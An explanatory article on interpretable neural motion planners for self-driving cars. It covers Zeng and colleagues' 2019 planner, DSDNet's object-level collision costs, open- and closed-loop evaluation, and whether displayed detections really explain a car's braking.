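# Interpretable neural motion planners: what detections and scene predictions explain about a self-driving car's actions

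## What a motion planner does and what it would take to explain one

A motion planner is the part of a driving system that picks the trajectory of the ego vehicle (the self-driving car itself) for the next few seconds. A trajectory is a sequence of positions with times attached, so it fixes speed as well as path. A car that stops at a red light and a car that runs it may follow the same path but have different trajectories. An interpretable neural motion planner is a neural network that chooses a trajectory and also produces intermediate outputs, which are anything besides the plan that a person can inspect, such as boxes around other vehicles or forecasts of where those vehicles will move. Researchers call these planners interpretable because of these outputs, but whether the outputs explain what the car does is a separate question.

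### The chain and the single network

*End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2021; first presented in 2019) describes the traditional self-driving system as a chain of four stages. Perception finds the other road users and estimates their positions and motion. Prediction estimates where they will go. Planning chooses a trajectory for the ego vehicle, and control turns that trajectory into steering, throttle and brake.

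Each stage passes the next an output that an engineer can read. *Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) notes that this lets engineers trace an error to its root when the car does something unexpected. If the car failed to brake for a cyclist, they can check whether perception missed the cyclist, prediction forecast the wrong path, or planning chose badly despite a correct forecast.

Problems arise where one stage passes its output to the next. As Zeng and colleagues point out, companies train each stage on its own objective, and the usual score for a detector weights every vehicle equally, although a car about to cut in matters far more than one parked far down the street. A better detector may therefore not produce better driving. The system also loses information between stages. A detector assigns a confidence to each possible object, and the system keeps only the objects above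 some threshold. Biswas, Casas and colleagues stress in *QuAD* (2024) that the planner receives no information about the rest. If the threshold is 0.5 and a half-hidden cyclist scores 0.4, the planner treats that part of the road as empty. The objects that are kept also lose detail because, as *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) notes, the system commonly reduces them to boxes. A box records the cyclist's position but not the outstretched arm that signals a turn.

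The opposite approach puts one neural network between the sensors and the steering. Pomerleau (1989) built an early example, *ALVINN*, at Carnegie Mellon University. The network took a video image of 30 by 32 pixels and a smaller image from a laser range finder, passed them through 29 hidden units, and activated one of 45 output units, each standing for a sharper or gentler turn. After training on 1,200 simulated road images, it steered a converted Chevy van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. A conventional image-processing system had driven the same course at twice that speed, but its algorithms had taken many months to develop and tune, while Pomerleau's network trained in half an hour.

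Pomerleau's follow-up paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, switched to what the field now calls imitation learning, in which the network learns to reproduce what a human driver did in the same situation. About five minutes of human driving was enough to train the network, and the van reached 20 miles per hour. But a good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings never show how to get back there. Pomerleau therefore shifted each camera image sideways in software to create 14 extra views in which the van appeared off-centre, and corrected the steering direction for each one.

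Imitation learning still has that weakness. A small error puts the car somewhere the human driver never was, where the network does worse, so the errors compound. Zeng and colleagues add that it is hard to build prior knowledge into such a network (for instance, that vehicles should not collide) and hard to analyse its mistakes. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) still lists the lack of interpretability as a significant challenge for end-to-end systems.

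ALVINN is also an early example of how a network's connections can be misleading about which inputs it needs. The connections from its range finder made sense on inspection, because obstacles in the area where a hidden unit responded to road lowered that unit's activation, and obstacles elsewhere raised it. But when Pomerleau gave the network a range image with no obstacles, its driving did not noticeably decline, so it did not need the range finder to follow the road, even though the sensor was connected to the steering.

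The two approaches have since converged. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many influential systems still represent objects, maps or occupancy explicitly, but are now called end-to-end because training connects all of these parts to the final driving task. Interpretable planners combine the two approaches in this way.

### Sensors, maps, forecasts and costs

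Many of these planners start from LiDAR, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and measures the distance to whatever reflects them. Each sweep yields a three-dimensional cloud of points. The planners often also use a high-definition map, which stores lanes, their boundaries, stop signs and similar features in far more detail than a navigation map. Software draws both onto a bird's-eye view (BEV), a top-down grid of the scene around the ego vehicle. Zeng and colleagues' grid, for example, is about 141 metres long and 80 metres wide, with 20-centimetre cells. Other planners build the same kind of grid from camera images.

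The network can use the grid to produce 3D detections, which are estimated boxes around other road users giving their position, size and heading. It can also forecast their motion. A marginal prediction is a probability distribution over one road user's future, while a joint scene prediction covers all road users' futures together, including how they depend on each other. Suppose a cyclist and an oncoming car are approaching a parked van, and the gap beside it is wide enough for only one of them. If the marginal predictions give each a 50% chance of going first, multiplying them gives a 25% chance that both enter the gap at once and a 25% chance that both wait forever. A joint prediction can give those outcomes almost no probability and split the rest between "cyclist first" and "car first". Some planners don't represent individual objects and instead predict occupancy, the probability that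 a given place is occupied at a given time, whatever occupies it.

Many planners then choose a trajectory by scoring samples. Software generates a large set of candidates that the car could physically drive, combining different curves with different accelerations. Each candidate receives a cost, a number that goes up with whatever the designers or the training data count against it, and the planner picks the candidate with the lowest. In symbols, with T for the set of candidates, x for the inputs and J for the cost:

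τ* = arg min J(τ, x), over all τ in T

Suppose a planner's cost function gives holding speed behind a cyclist 8 for collision risk and 0 for delay, and gives braking 1 for risk and 2 for delay. The totals are 8 and 3, so the car brakes, and a person can see from the breakdown that collision risk decided the choice. But the breakdown exists only if the designers built it in. A network can also compute the total cost J directly from its internal features, in which case a person sees only the 8, with no indication of whether the cyclist contributed to it.

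### A cyclist appears on the screen and the car brakes

A passenger who sees a box labelled "cyclist" on the car's display and feels the car slow down a moment later will naturally say that it braked for the cyclist. That explanation combines three separate claims about the box.

The first claim is that the box is readable, meaning that a person can understand it and check it against the street to see whether it is correct. The second is that the network computes the plan from the box. The third is that the intermediate outputs are complete, so that nothing outside them affects the plan. A planner may satisfy the first claim and fail the other two, and a passenger could not tell from the screen.

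"It braked for the cyclist" is true only if there was a cyclist and the plan depended on the cyclist: with the cyclist removed and everything else unchanged, the car would have braked later, less, or not at all. The size of that change is the cyclist's object relevance. The ego vehicle may instead have been responding only to the brake lights of a car ahead, which was itself braking for the cyclist. Or a traffic light may have turned red. In that case, removing the cyclist changes nothing because the light alone was enough to stop the car, even if the planner also penalized driving too close to the cyclist. Removing a single object can therefore miss a cause when another cause would have produced the same action.

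A car may brake for a cyclist without using the box that its screen shows around the cyclist. Its network may have one branch that draws boxes and another that plans, both fed by the same camera images. When the two branches disagree, the screen will mislead. To test whether the box affects the plan, someone has to change the box and leave the images alone.

Guan and colleagues make a related distinction between auxiliary supervision and an auxiliary interface. Auxiliary supervision is an extra task that helps the network during training and that engineers may then discard, while an auxiliary interface stays visible when the car drives. Even when an output stays visible, the planner may not use it. Biswas and colleagues argue that auxiliary outputs the planner does not use at run time cannot explain the plan, because nothing guarantees that they agree with it.

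Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) asked similar questions about an actual system in *Seeing Is Not Steering*. They froze an existing planner and had a separate vision-language model write a sheet of facts about each scene, such as the colour of the traffic light and the free distance ahead. They then asked whether each fact was right, whether it changed the driving, and whether the change helped. On real camera images, the model missed about a third of the red lights. When a learned component received the facts as input, removing them changed its choice of path in more than a third of the scenes on a hard benchmark, so the component was using them. However, the facts did not improve its driving. It scored 35.5 with them and 36.7 without, a difference within the margin of error.

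They also tried a simple rule that rejects any candidate path contradicting a stated fact, so every rejection has a known reason. The score rose from 41.2 to 43.6. The rule scored 2.0 points more than a control that made changes in the same scenes without using any facts, but the margin of error on that difference just includes zero, so it could be due to chance. The simulator confirmed the stated fact in only 40% of the scenes where the rule changed the path, so a recorded reason can cause a change and still be false. The facts are also an incomplete explanation, because the frozen planner proposes and ranks its paths from the camera images without using them.

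### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Researchers mostly judge planners by how well they drive, which they measure with open-loop or closed-loop tests. An open-loop test gives the planner a recorded moment and compares its plan with what the human driver did next, without carrying out the plan. A closed-loop test lets the planner drive in simulation, where it must deal with the consequences of its actions, including its mistakes.

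The most common open-loop measure is L2 error, the distance in metres between the planned positions and those recorded from the human driver, typically over the next one, two and three seconds. Another is collision rate. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, in which software places a box the size of the ego vehicle at each planned position and checks whether it overlaps the recorded boxes of other road users. Those road users move as recorded, regardless of the plan. The check can also be crude. With half-metre grid cells, it counted about 2% of the human drivers' own trajectories as collisions, although none of them had hit anything.

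The two measures can rank planners in opposite orders. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, a network trained only to imitate was 1.92 metres from the human position after three seconds, against 2.35 metres for their planner with learned costs, but its plans collided more than twice as often (1.72% against 0.78%).

A planner can also score well in open-loop tests without sensing its surroundings. Zhai and colleagues built a small network with no camera or LiDAR input. It received only the car's past path, speed and acceleration and a command such as "turn left". On nuScenes, a widely used set of recordings from Boston and Singapore, its average distance from the human path was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for a leading camera-based planner. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that much of the reason is that 73.9%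 of the nuScenes data is driving straight ahead. A rule that continues straight at the current speed came within 0.83 metres of the human path on average. Its weakness became apparent only when they counted how often a plan ran into the edge of the road, which happened 8.6% of the time, against less than 2% for an established camera-based planner.

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends open-loop testing, arguing that the fault lies in the choice of test data and measures, and that tests that are fast and need few resources speed up development. That seems fair, but no choice of recordings will show whether a planner can recover from its own errors.

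Closed-loop tests count the collisions that the planner itself causes. They usually also report route completion, the share of the assigned route that the car covers, because a car that never moved would otherwise score as safe. The drawback is that the results depend on how faithfully the simulator imitates sensors and other drivers. Guan and colleagues report that safety-aware open-loop scores track closed-loop results better than distance does, though the two kinds of test still rank some planners in opposite order.

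### Evidence about the three claims

Open-loop and closed-loop driving scores measure how well the car drives. A planner could complete every route without a collision even if its display had no influence on its driving, so testing the three claims requires other evidence, of which five kinds are available.

The structure of the computation can settle some cases without an experiment. If nothing leads from the boxes to the plan, the planner doesn't use the boxes, however accurate they are. If sensor information can reach the plan only through the boxes, they are complete by construction. Most designs fall between these two cases, and a diagram of them shows that a connection exists but not how strong it is, as with ALVINN's range finder.

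Ablation means removing or altering one part of a system to see what it contributes. Researchers can retrain a planner without its detection task and then test how it drives. A lower score shows that learning to detect objects improved the planner's driving on average, but it is weak evidence about why the car braked at one particular junction.

Changing the input comes closer to that because it can measure how much an object matters to the plan in a single scene. It can also reveal a problem with a whole design. When Li and colleagues replaced all of one planner's camera images with blanks, its detections collapsed but its planned path hardly changed. But erasing a cyclist from an image removes both the pixels and the detection box, so a changed plan shows that the cyclist mattered, not whether the box did.

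Measurements inside the network include attention weights, which indicate how much one element of a transformer network draws on another, and the activity of internal features. Finding the cyclist in these measurements shows that the information is present. To show that the planner uses it, researchers have to alter the feature and check whether the plan changes, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) does.

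Records from vehicles on the road show how finished products behave in real traffic. An investigator can compare what the system detected with what was there, and with what the car then did. But nobody can rerun the same event without, for example, a cyclist who was there, so a record alone is seldom enough to prove that the planner used a particular output. If a car brakes hard when none of its recorded outputs gives a reason to, though, something outside those outputs affected the plan, so they don't fully explain it.

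## Detections produced beside the plan: the neural motion planner of 2019

Zeng and colleagues at Uber's self-driving unit and the University of Toronto built a planner that uses a single network to draw boxes around other vehicles, forecast where they will go, and choose a trajectory. They presented it as the first motion planner that was both interpretable and learnable end to end, and researchers later designed several planners to improve on it. The network's structure is simple enough to show, without an experiment, whether the plan depends on the boxes.

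### One network with two branches

The input includes ten LiDAR sweeps covering about one second. Because the car moves during that second, software lines up the sweeps with its current position, so that a parked van stays in the same place across sweeps while a moving one shifts. The software then divides the space around the car into cells, stacked in 27 layers, and records only whether a laser point fell inside each cell. The map is added to the same grid as extra layers, with separate ones for features such as roads, lanes, lane boundaries, intersections and traffic lights.

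This stack enters a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across a grid. The network's backbone, the part shared by its two branches, turns the stack into a coarser grid with cells 80 centimetres wide. Each cell holds 256 learned numbers, called features, which have no assigned meaning. Both branches take this feature grid as input.

The perception branch produces the boxes. At every cell it starts from 12 template boxes of different sizes, shapes and orientations. For each template it outputs the probability that a vehicle is there and corrections that turn the template into a box with the vehicle's estimated position, size and heading. It outputs these corrections for the present and for every half-second up to three seconds ahead, and the later boxes are the motion forecast. Each detection has a single forecast rather than a probability distribution over several futures,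 so if a car ahead might turn or go straight on, the forecast can show only one of the two.

The branch detects only vehicles because the training data has labels only for vehicles. It produces no boxes for pedestrians, although laser points from them still enter the backbone.

The cost branch restores the original 20-centimetre resolution and outputs seven maps, one for each time step from the present to three seconds ahead. Each map assigns a cost to every position the ego vehicle might occupy at that time. Together the maps form what Zeng and colleagues call the cost volume, which contains nearly two million numbers. The centre of a junction might have a high cost one second from now, while another car is crossing it, and a low cost two seconds later.

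### Choosing the cheapest trajectory

The cost of a trajectory is the sum of the costs at the positions it passes through:

s* = arg min Σₜ cₜ(sₜ), over all sampled trajectories s

Here sₜ is the ego vehicle's position at time step t, cₜ(sₜ) is the map's value at that position for that time step, and s* is the trajectory with the lowest total. Suppose a truck has stopped ahead. A candidate that holds speed might collect costs of 1, 1, 1, 2, 8, 20 and 30, a total of 63, while one that brakes collects 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3, a total of 15, so the planner brakes. The individual figures also show that the costs of holding speed rise sharply from about two seconds onwards.

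Finding the best-scoring of all the trajectories a real car could drive would take too much computation, so the planner scores a random sample. Half the paths are straight lines, a quarter are arcs of circles and a quarter are clothoids, which are curves whose bend tightens in proportion to the distance along them. A car driving at constant speed traces a clothoid when the driver turns the steering wheel at a steady rate. The sampler picks at random how quickly the clothoid tightens, then starts the path at the point on the curve that matches the car's current steering angle.

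For each path, the sampler also draws a constant acceleration a between −5 and 5 metres per second squared and applies it to the current speed v₀, so that v(t) = v₀ + at. The path and speed together give a position at each time step, and the planner looks up the cost there. Because these lookups take little computation, the planner can run in real time.

*Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (Sadat, Casas and colleagues, 2020) points out that the lookup uses only the centre of the ego vehicle. A position half a metre to the side of a parked car may be empty road, but it needs a high cost in the cost map because an ego vehicle centred there would hit the parked car with its side. Low-cost areas therefore show where the ego vehicle's centre can go, and they are narrower than the free space.

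### Training a cost that has no correct value

People can label where a vehicle was, but nobody can label what a patch of road should cost. The cost volume therefore has no ground truth, and Zeng and colleagues had to train it indirectly. The combined loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, has two parts:

L = L_perception + β L_planning

The number β sets how much the planning part counts. The perception part compares the boxes with labelled ones:

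L_perception = Σ (L_cla + α Σₜ L_reg,ₜ)

L_cla penalizes wrong probabilities, such as a high score for a template with no vehicle in it. L_reg,ₜ penalizes errors in position, size and heading at time step t. Because t covers future steps as well as the present one, this term trains both detection and forecasting. The number α balances the two kinds of error.

The planning part compares the human driver's trajectory with a set of randomly sampled ones. For a single training example it is:

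L_planning = maxᵢ Σₜ [ĉₜ − cᵢ,ₜ + dᵢ,ₜ + γᵢ,ₜ]₊

At time step t, ĉₜ is the cost at the human driver's position, cᵢ,ₜ is the cost at sampled trajectory i's position, and dᵢ,ₜ is the distance between the two positions. γᵢ,ₜ is a fixed penalty that applies if the sampled trajectory breaks a traffic rule at that time step, for example by moving off before a red light has changed or by colliding with another vehicle. The brackets with a plus sign turn any negative result into zero.

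The sampled position's cost must exceed the human position's by a margin of at least the distance plus the penalty. Suppose the human position has a cost of 2, and a sampled position 4 metres away has a cost of 5. The loss at that step is 2 − 5 + 4 = 1, so training pushes the two costs further apart until they differ by 4. If the sampled trajectory also runs a red light and the penalty is 10, they must differ by 14. Because of the max, training uses only the sampled trajectory with the largest total loss. This general method is called max-margin learning.

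This loss depends only on the differences between costs. Adding 50 to every number in the cost volume would change neither the loss nor the chosen trajectory, so Zeng and colleagues limit the values to between −1,000 and 1,000 to stop them drifting. For the same reason, a cost of 40 at some spot is meaningful only relative to the costs elsewhere.

The human trajectory passes through only a small part of the grid, so learning from the planning loss alone is slow and difficult. Zeng and colleagues added the perception loss, which covers every vehicle in view, to give the backbone much more to learn from and to make the planner more interpretable. In Guan and colleagues' terms, detection here is auxiliary supervision, but the engineers keep the detector running after training.

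*Lift, Splat, Shoot* (Philion and Fidler, 2020) adapted the design to cameras and scored 1,000 template trajectories on a learned cost map. Instead of using the max-margin loss, it trained the network to classify which template was closest to the human path.

### Fewer collisions, but further from the human path

Zeng and colleagues trained and tested the planner on 6,500 recorded driving scenarios from several North American cities, keeping 1,000 for the final test. They compared it with four simpler planners in open-loop tests. The ego-motion planner extrapolates from the car's past positions and receives no sensor data. The imitation planner has the same backbone as the full planner but outputs the human trajectory directly. Adaptive cruise control follows the centre of the lane and keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The fourth planner samples trajectories as the full planner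 does but scores them with hand-written costs.

| Planner | Distance from human position after 3 s (m) | Collisions within 3 s (%) | Touching a solid yellow line within 3 s (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-motion only | 2.03 | 1.81 | 6.73 |
| Imitation | 1.92 | 1.72 | 5.38 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 2.80 | 2.39 | 0.64 |
| Hand-written costs | 2.99 | 2.21 | 5.02 |
| Learned costs (full planner) | 2.35 | 0.78 | 2.99 |

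The full planner had less than half the collision rate of any other. But even the ego-motion planner stayed closer to the human path than the full planner did, much like Zhai and colleagues' network without sensors. Zeng and colleagues explain that the ego-motion and imitation planners train directly on distance from the human path, so they do well on that measure but still collide often. The imitation planner's training also included no penalty for collisions, which may partly explain its higher collision rate.

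The planner with hand-written costs is the only one of the three neural planners with sensor input that definitely computes its plan from boxes. It gives a cost of 0 to road that the car can reach by driving forward, 255 to any area inside a detected vehicle's box and 100 to everything else, and it also takes the forecasts into account. If it swerves, a person can trace the cost to a particular box. It collided almost three times as often as the full planner, though less often than the imitation planner up to two and a half seconds ahead. A scheme with only three cost levels is very crude and can't, for instance, give a higher cost to passing close to a vehicle than to passing at a distance, so the comparison with the full planner doesn't show that planning from boxes is a bad idea.

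### What the boxes and the cost maps show

Zeng and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that the full planner is interpretable, and the first is detection accuracy. They count a detected box as correct if the area it shares with the labelled box is at least 70% of the area the two cover together. They then compute average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses vehicles or reports vehicles that aren't there. The planner scored 81.1, against 78.8 for the best of four dedicated detectors. Under looser and stricter overlap requirements, other detectors sometimes scored slightly higher. The test left out vehicles that no laser pulse had hit.

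The network's forecasts of a vehicle's position three seconds ahead were off by 1.31 metres on average, compared with 1.52 for the better of two earlier systems. Most of the network's error lay along the vehicle's direction of travel (1.15 metres) rather than across it (0.37), so it was better at forecasting which way a vehicle would go than how fast.

These good results support the claim that the boxes are readable, since a person who compares a box with the street will usually find that it is right. But accuracy doesn't show whether the plan depends on the boxes, because the same tests could be run on a detector that plays no part in driving. Zeng and colleagues compare their planner with such detectors.

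The planner doesn't use the detected boxes to choose a trajectory. The feature grid feeds the perception branch and the cost branch separately, and neither the cost branch nor the trajectory sampler receives the boxes. An engineer could delete the whole perception branch after training, and the planner would choose the same trajectories. The paper calls the boxes "intermediate representations", even though no later part of the network uses them.

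Other vehicles influence the cost branch during training, through the collision penalty and through the features trained by both losses. After training, the penalty affects planning only through the network's weights. The planner never checks a candidate trajectory against a detected box while driving.

The boxes cannot show everything that affects the plan either. Laser points from the pedestrian without a box can raise the costs around her and make the car brake while the display shows an empty crossing. Traffic lights also affect the costs without appearing as boxes, because they reach the cost branch through the map.

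The third kind of evidence is a set of pictures of the cost maps. They show the scene from above, with the low-cost areas for each time step in a different colour, alongside the boxes, the forecasts, the planned trajectory and the human one. In one example, the low-cost area splits to allow more than one manoeuvre. Others show the car following its lane in heavy traffic and avoiding a collision. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* says such pictures help people understand the planner's decisions and make failures to understand the scene clearly visible.

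The planner certainly uses the cost maps, which can't be said of the boxes, but the maps are much harder to read. The planner chooses the trajectory with the lowest summed cost, and given the set of candidates, nothing else affects the choice. A person can see that the map penalizes a patch of road two seconds from now, but the map doesn't separate the cost of a possible collision from the cost of crossing a lane boundary, and there is no correct value to check it against. If a forecast box covers the high-cost patch, the vehicle in the box may well be the reason, but the viewer has to infer that connection.

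### Can an output explain a plan that doesn't use it?

Abbas Sadat, Sergio Casas and Raquel Urtasun co-wrote both the 2019 paper, which had seven authors, and the two later papers that criticize its design. In the first critique, Sadat and colleagues argue that because separate branches produce the boxes and the costs, the two can be inconsistent, and the planner "might ignore detections or motion forecasts" and drive unsafely. For example, the network could draw a correct box around a stopped truck and still assign a low cost to driving through it.

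Biswas and colleagues took the argument further four years later. They group the 2019 planner with ALVINN, among systems that go from sensor data to a plan with no interpretable stage in between, and they treat its boxes as a by-product of training. They argue that in this design, among others, unused outputs cannot explain a plan because nothing guarantees that the outputs and the plan agree.

Both papers also compared the 2019 design with their own. Sadat and colleagues found that its plans collided within five seconds in 5.22% of cases, compared with 1.78% for their planner. In Biswas and colleagues' closed-loop simulations of difficult highway situations, it collided in 14.2% of scenarios, compared with 2.1% for theirs. These results only weakly support the objection. Sadat and colleagues say only that the gap could be due to their consistent use of perception outputs, and they mention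 other differences that may have contributed, including the way the 2019 planner reads costs at a single point. Nor does using readable outputs guarantee that a planner drives well. In the highway simulations, a third planner that computes its plan from predicted occupancy collided in 30.5% of scenarios, about twice as often as the 2019 design.

The objection is right that the network's structure does not guarantee that the boxes and the plan agree, but the boxes may still help explain the plan. Suppose two doctors look at the same X-ray. One writes a report, and the other, without reading it, decides whether to operate. The report had no effect on the decision, but it is decent evidence of what the surgeon could see.

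A defender of the 2019 design can make the same case for the boxes. Both branches use the same features, so neither can respond to a truck that the features leave out. Training also pushes the branches towards agreement, because one loss rewards a box around a truck and the other penalizes low costs on trajectories that hit it. In ordinary traffic, a network that has learned both tasks well should seldom draw a box around a vehicle and plan a path through it.

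Disagreements can help engineers find the fault. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* argues, for side outputs in general, that if the network fails to detect an object, the features shared by both tasks may have lacked the necessary information, and the planner may have failed for the same reason. If the car hit a stopped truck that had no box, engineers would first examine the sensors and the backbone. This inference is uncertain, since the perception branch could have missed a truck that was present in the features. The inference is much safer when the truck had an accurate box. The information must then have been in the features, because the perception branch has no other source, so the fault probably lies in the cost branch or the set of candidates.

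This is a benefit, and it matches Zeng and colleagues' claim that the outputs help people understand failures. It is less clear whether engineers diagnose failures faster with these outputs. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), a systematic review, found no user studies among the methods it classes as auxiliary explanations, in which a system produces extra information about how it reached its output.

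The reply is also limited because an accurate box shows only that information about the truck was available to the cost branch, which can use anything else in the features as well. The branch might have learned to slow down at a certain kind of junction whether or not a truck is there. If the car brakes near a detected truck at such a junction, the box doesn't show whether the truck or the junction caused the braking. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) finds that learned correlations without a sound causal basis frequently affect the predictions of end-to-end driving models.

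Researchers could measure how often the two branches disagree. For each vehicle the network detects, they could look up the costs in the area its forecast box covers and count how often those costs are no higher than on the open road nearby. Zeng and colleagues report detection accuracy and planning accuracy separately, with no such count. If disagreements were rare, the boxes would be a good guide to what the planner usually avoids, although the plan would still not depend on them.

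## Costs charged to predicted objects, and joint prediction of the scene

*DSDNet* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) connects the detected vehicles to the choice of trajectory, which the 2019 planner did not do. Like that planner, it detects vehicles, forecasts their motion and plans from one shared backbone, but it also adds a cost to a candidate trajectory for every detected vehicle the trajectory might hit. A person can look at these costs to see which vehicle raised a trajectory's total cost.

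### From one detection to many possible futures

The input, the backbone and the detection branch are much the same as before, except that each box now has an estimated speed instead of a forecast. For each box, the software samples 200 trajectories that the vehicle could drive over the next three seconds, using the same kinds of curves that the 2019 planner sampled for the ego vehicle. The sampling starts from the detected position, speed and heading, so a vehicle that the detector misses has no predicted future.

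The network must then work out how likely each trajectory is, given that the vehicles affect one another. It does this with an energy, a number that is low for a likely combination of trajectories and high for an unlikely one. For N vehicles with trajectories s₁ to s_N, and inputs X:

p(s₁, …, s_N | X) = exp(−E) / Z

E = Σᵢ E_traj(sᵢ | X) + Σ E_coll(sᵢ, sⱼ), with the second sum over pairs of vehicles

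Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A small neural network computes E_traj, the energy of one vehicle's trajectory taken alone, from the features around the vehicle's box and at seven points along the trajectory. E_coll is a hand-written rule that gives a fixed penalty if two trajectories collide and zero if they don't. It encodes the prior knowledge that drivers try not to hit each other.

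With ten vehicles and 200 trajectories each, there are about 10²³ combinations, far too many to add up. DSDNet instead uses message passing, an algorithm that works through the vehicles in pairs. For each pair, it computes a message, a list with one number for each of the second vehicle's trajectories. The number is low if that trajectory would collide with a likely trajectory of the first vehicle. Multiplying a vehicle's incoming messages by its own exp(−E_traj) and scaling the results to sum to 1 gives its marginal prediction, a probability for each of its 200 trajectories.

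In an invented example, two cars approach a narrow stretch of road, and each can go or wait. Considered separately, each car is equally likely to do either, so E_traj is 0 for both options. The penalty if both go is 3. The message to the second car is then e⁻³ + 1 ≈ 1.05 for "go" and 1 + 1 = 2 for "wait". Its probability of going is therefore 1.05/3.05, or about 34%, compared with 50% without the penalty. The first car has the same probability of going.

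With more than two vehicles, the answer is usually approximate because messages can travel in loops. Zeng and colleagues report that the numbers settled within five rounds and that the whole prediction step took less than a tenth of a second on average.

DSDNet's forecasts were tested on nuScenes and on ATG4D, a dataset of about 5,000 recordings Uber made in several North American cities. After three seconds, the most likely forecast was 1.22 metres from the vehicle's true position on ATG4D, against 1.31 for the 2019 planner, and 1.27 against 1.40 on nuScenes. The share of vehicles whose forecast collided with another's fell much more, from 5.9 per thousand to 0.2 on ATG4D and from 6.5 to 0.2 on nuScenes. In CARLA, a driving simulator, the network received the true positions of other vehicles instead of detecting them. The mean squared distance between the true path and the best of DSDNet's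 12 forecasts was 0.195 in one simulated town and 0.213 in another, against 0.279 and 0.290 for the best earlier system.

An ablation separates the effects of the two changes to forecasting. With a single forecast per vehicle, the collision rate was 4.9 per thousand. Predicting many futures cut it to 2.4, and adding the collision penalty cut it to 0.2. The penalty left the average distance error unchanged at 1.22 metres, so its benefit was making the forecasts consistent with each other. This matters to anyone reading them, because two forecasts that pass through each other can't both be right.

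### An itemized bill for each trajectory

The planner still picks the cheapest of its sampled candidates, but it computes the cost differently. For a candidate τ:

C(τ) = C_traj(τ | X) + Σᵢ λ · P(vehicle i's future collides with τ)

The sum on the right has one entry per detected vehicle. Each entry is λ, the fixed penalty for a collision, multiplied by the collision probability from the marginal prediction. If a car has a 30% chance of taking a trajectory that would hit the ego vehicle on path τ, its entry is 0.3λ. Zeng and colleagues call this the expected collision cost.

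The other term, C_traj, is a learned score for the whole candidate. It is computed from the backbone's features by a network with the same layout as the E_traj network but separate weights. C_traj has to cover everything the collision entries leave out, such as lanes and traffic lights.

Training combines the max-margin planning loss of the 2019 design with losses for detection and prediction. The prediction loss treats forecasting as a choice among the sampled trajectories, where the correct choice is the one closest to the vehicle's actual path. When Zeng and colleagues trained on the planning loss alone, the network did not learn reasonable detections or predictions. Computing the plan from an intermediate output therefore does not make that output readable, and DSDNet needed labels to learn readable detections and predictions.

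This invented example assumes a planner of this type that can detect cyclists as well as cars. The collision penalty λ is 100, and the planner compares two candidates, "keep speed" and "brake". Keeping speed has a learned cost of 10. A car in the next lane will cut in with probability 0.30, which adds 30, and a cyclist will be in the way with probability 0.05, which adds 5. Braking avoids both and has a learned cost of 25.

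| Situation | Cost of "keep speed" | Cost of "brake" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both objects charged | 10 + 30 + 5 = 45 | 25 | Brake |
| Car's charge removed | 10 + 5 = 15 | 25 | Keep speed |
| Cyclist's charge removed | 10 + 30 = 40 | 25 | Brake |
| Learned cost raised to 30, no object charged | 30 | 25 | Brake |

In the first three rows, the costs show clearly that the ego vehicle braked for the car, since it would have kept its speed without the car's cost. The cyclist also added to the total, but too little to matter. A passenger who saw both boxes on the screen might well have guessed that the vehicle braked for the cyclist.

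The last row, the learned cost C_traj, is hard to interpret. It is computed from the raw scene features, so it can raise a candidate's cost for reasons that no other row shows. A light may be red, a pedestrian may have stepped out, or the network may have picked up a habit from the training data, and the row would read only "learned cost: 30" in each case. The real DSDNet detected only vehicles, so a pedestrian could influence its plan only through this term.

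DSDNet therefore uses its predictions in planning, but they don't completely explain its plans. To check whether the plan in a particular scene depended on the object costs, an engineer can set them all to zero and run the planner again. If the car still brakes, the learned term alone was enough to cause the braking.

Object relevance is defined by removing the object from the input, which can have a different effect from removing its charge. If the car in the example vanished from the LiDAR data, the learned cost of keeping speed might also fall, because the features would change. Other vehicles' probabilities might shift through message passing. For example, a van that had been waiting for the car might become more likely to pull out. The learned term may also contain a second charge for the same car, because training can reduce the planning loss through C_traj as well as through the predictions.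 The charge of 30 would then be only part of what the car contributed.

In open-loop tests on ATG4D, DSDNet's plans collided within three seconds in 0.26% of cases, a third of the 2019 planner's 0.78%. They touched or crossed a lane boundary in 1.55% of cases, against 2.99%, and ended 2.02 metres from the human driver's position, against 2.35. Zeng and colleagues then varied what the planner knew about the future:

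| Predictions used in planning | Collisions within 3 s (%) | Lane violations within 3 s (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 1.64 |
| Most likely future of each vehicle | 0.45 | 1.60 |
| All sampled futures, weighted by probability | 0.26 | 1.55 |

The predictions clearly help, since using all of them more than halves the collision rate. But the version without any was already better than the 2019 planner, so about a third of the improvement over that planner came from something else in the design. That version, which had no cost for any object, still avoided collisions in 99.4% of cases. Most of these recordings are probably ordinary driving, where the choice between sensible trajectories matters little. Even so, the planner can evidently avoid other vehicles largely through the learned term alone, so the worry about the last row of the invented bill is realistic.

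### What a sum over objects leaves out

DSDNet predicts the scene jointly, using an energy defined over all vehicles together, but its planner computes costs from only the marginals. The dependence between vehicles influences those marginals, but they don't specify which vehicles' futures are likely to occur together.

Suppose the ego vehicle wants to drive through a gap, and two other cars may each enter it with probability 0.5. With a collision penalty of 100, each car adds 50 to the cost of going, for a total of 100. That total is the same however the two cars' decisions are related, although the chance that the gap is blocked is not:

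| How the two cars behave | Summed collision cost | Chance that the gap is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of them enters | 100 | 1 |
| They decide independently | 100 | 0.75 |
| They enter together or not at all | 100 | 0.5 |

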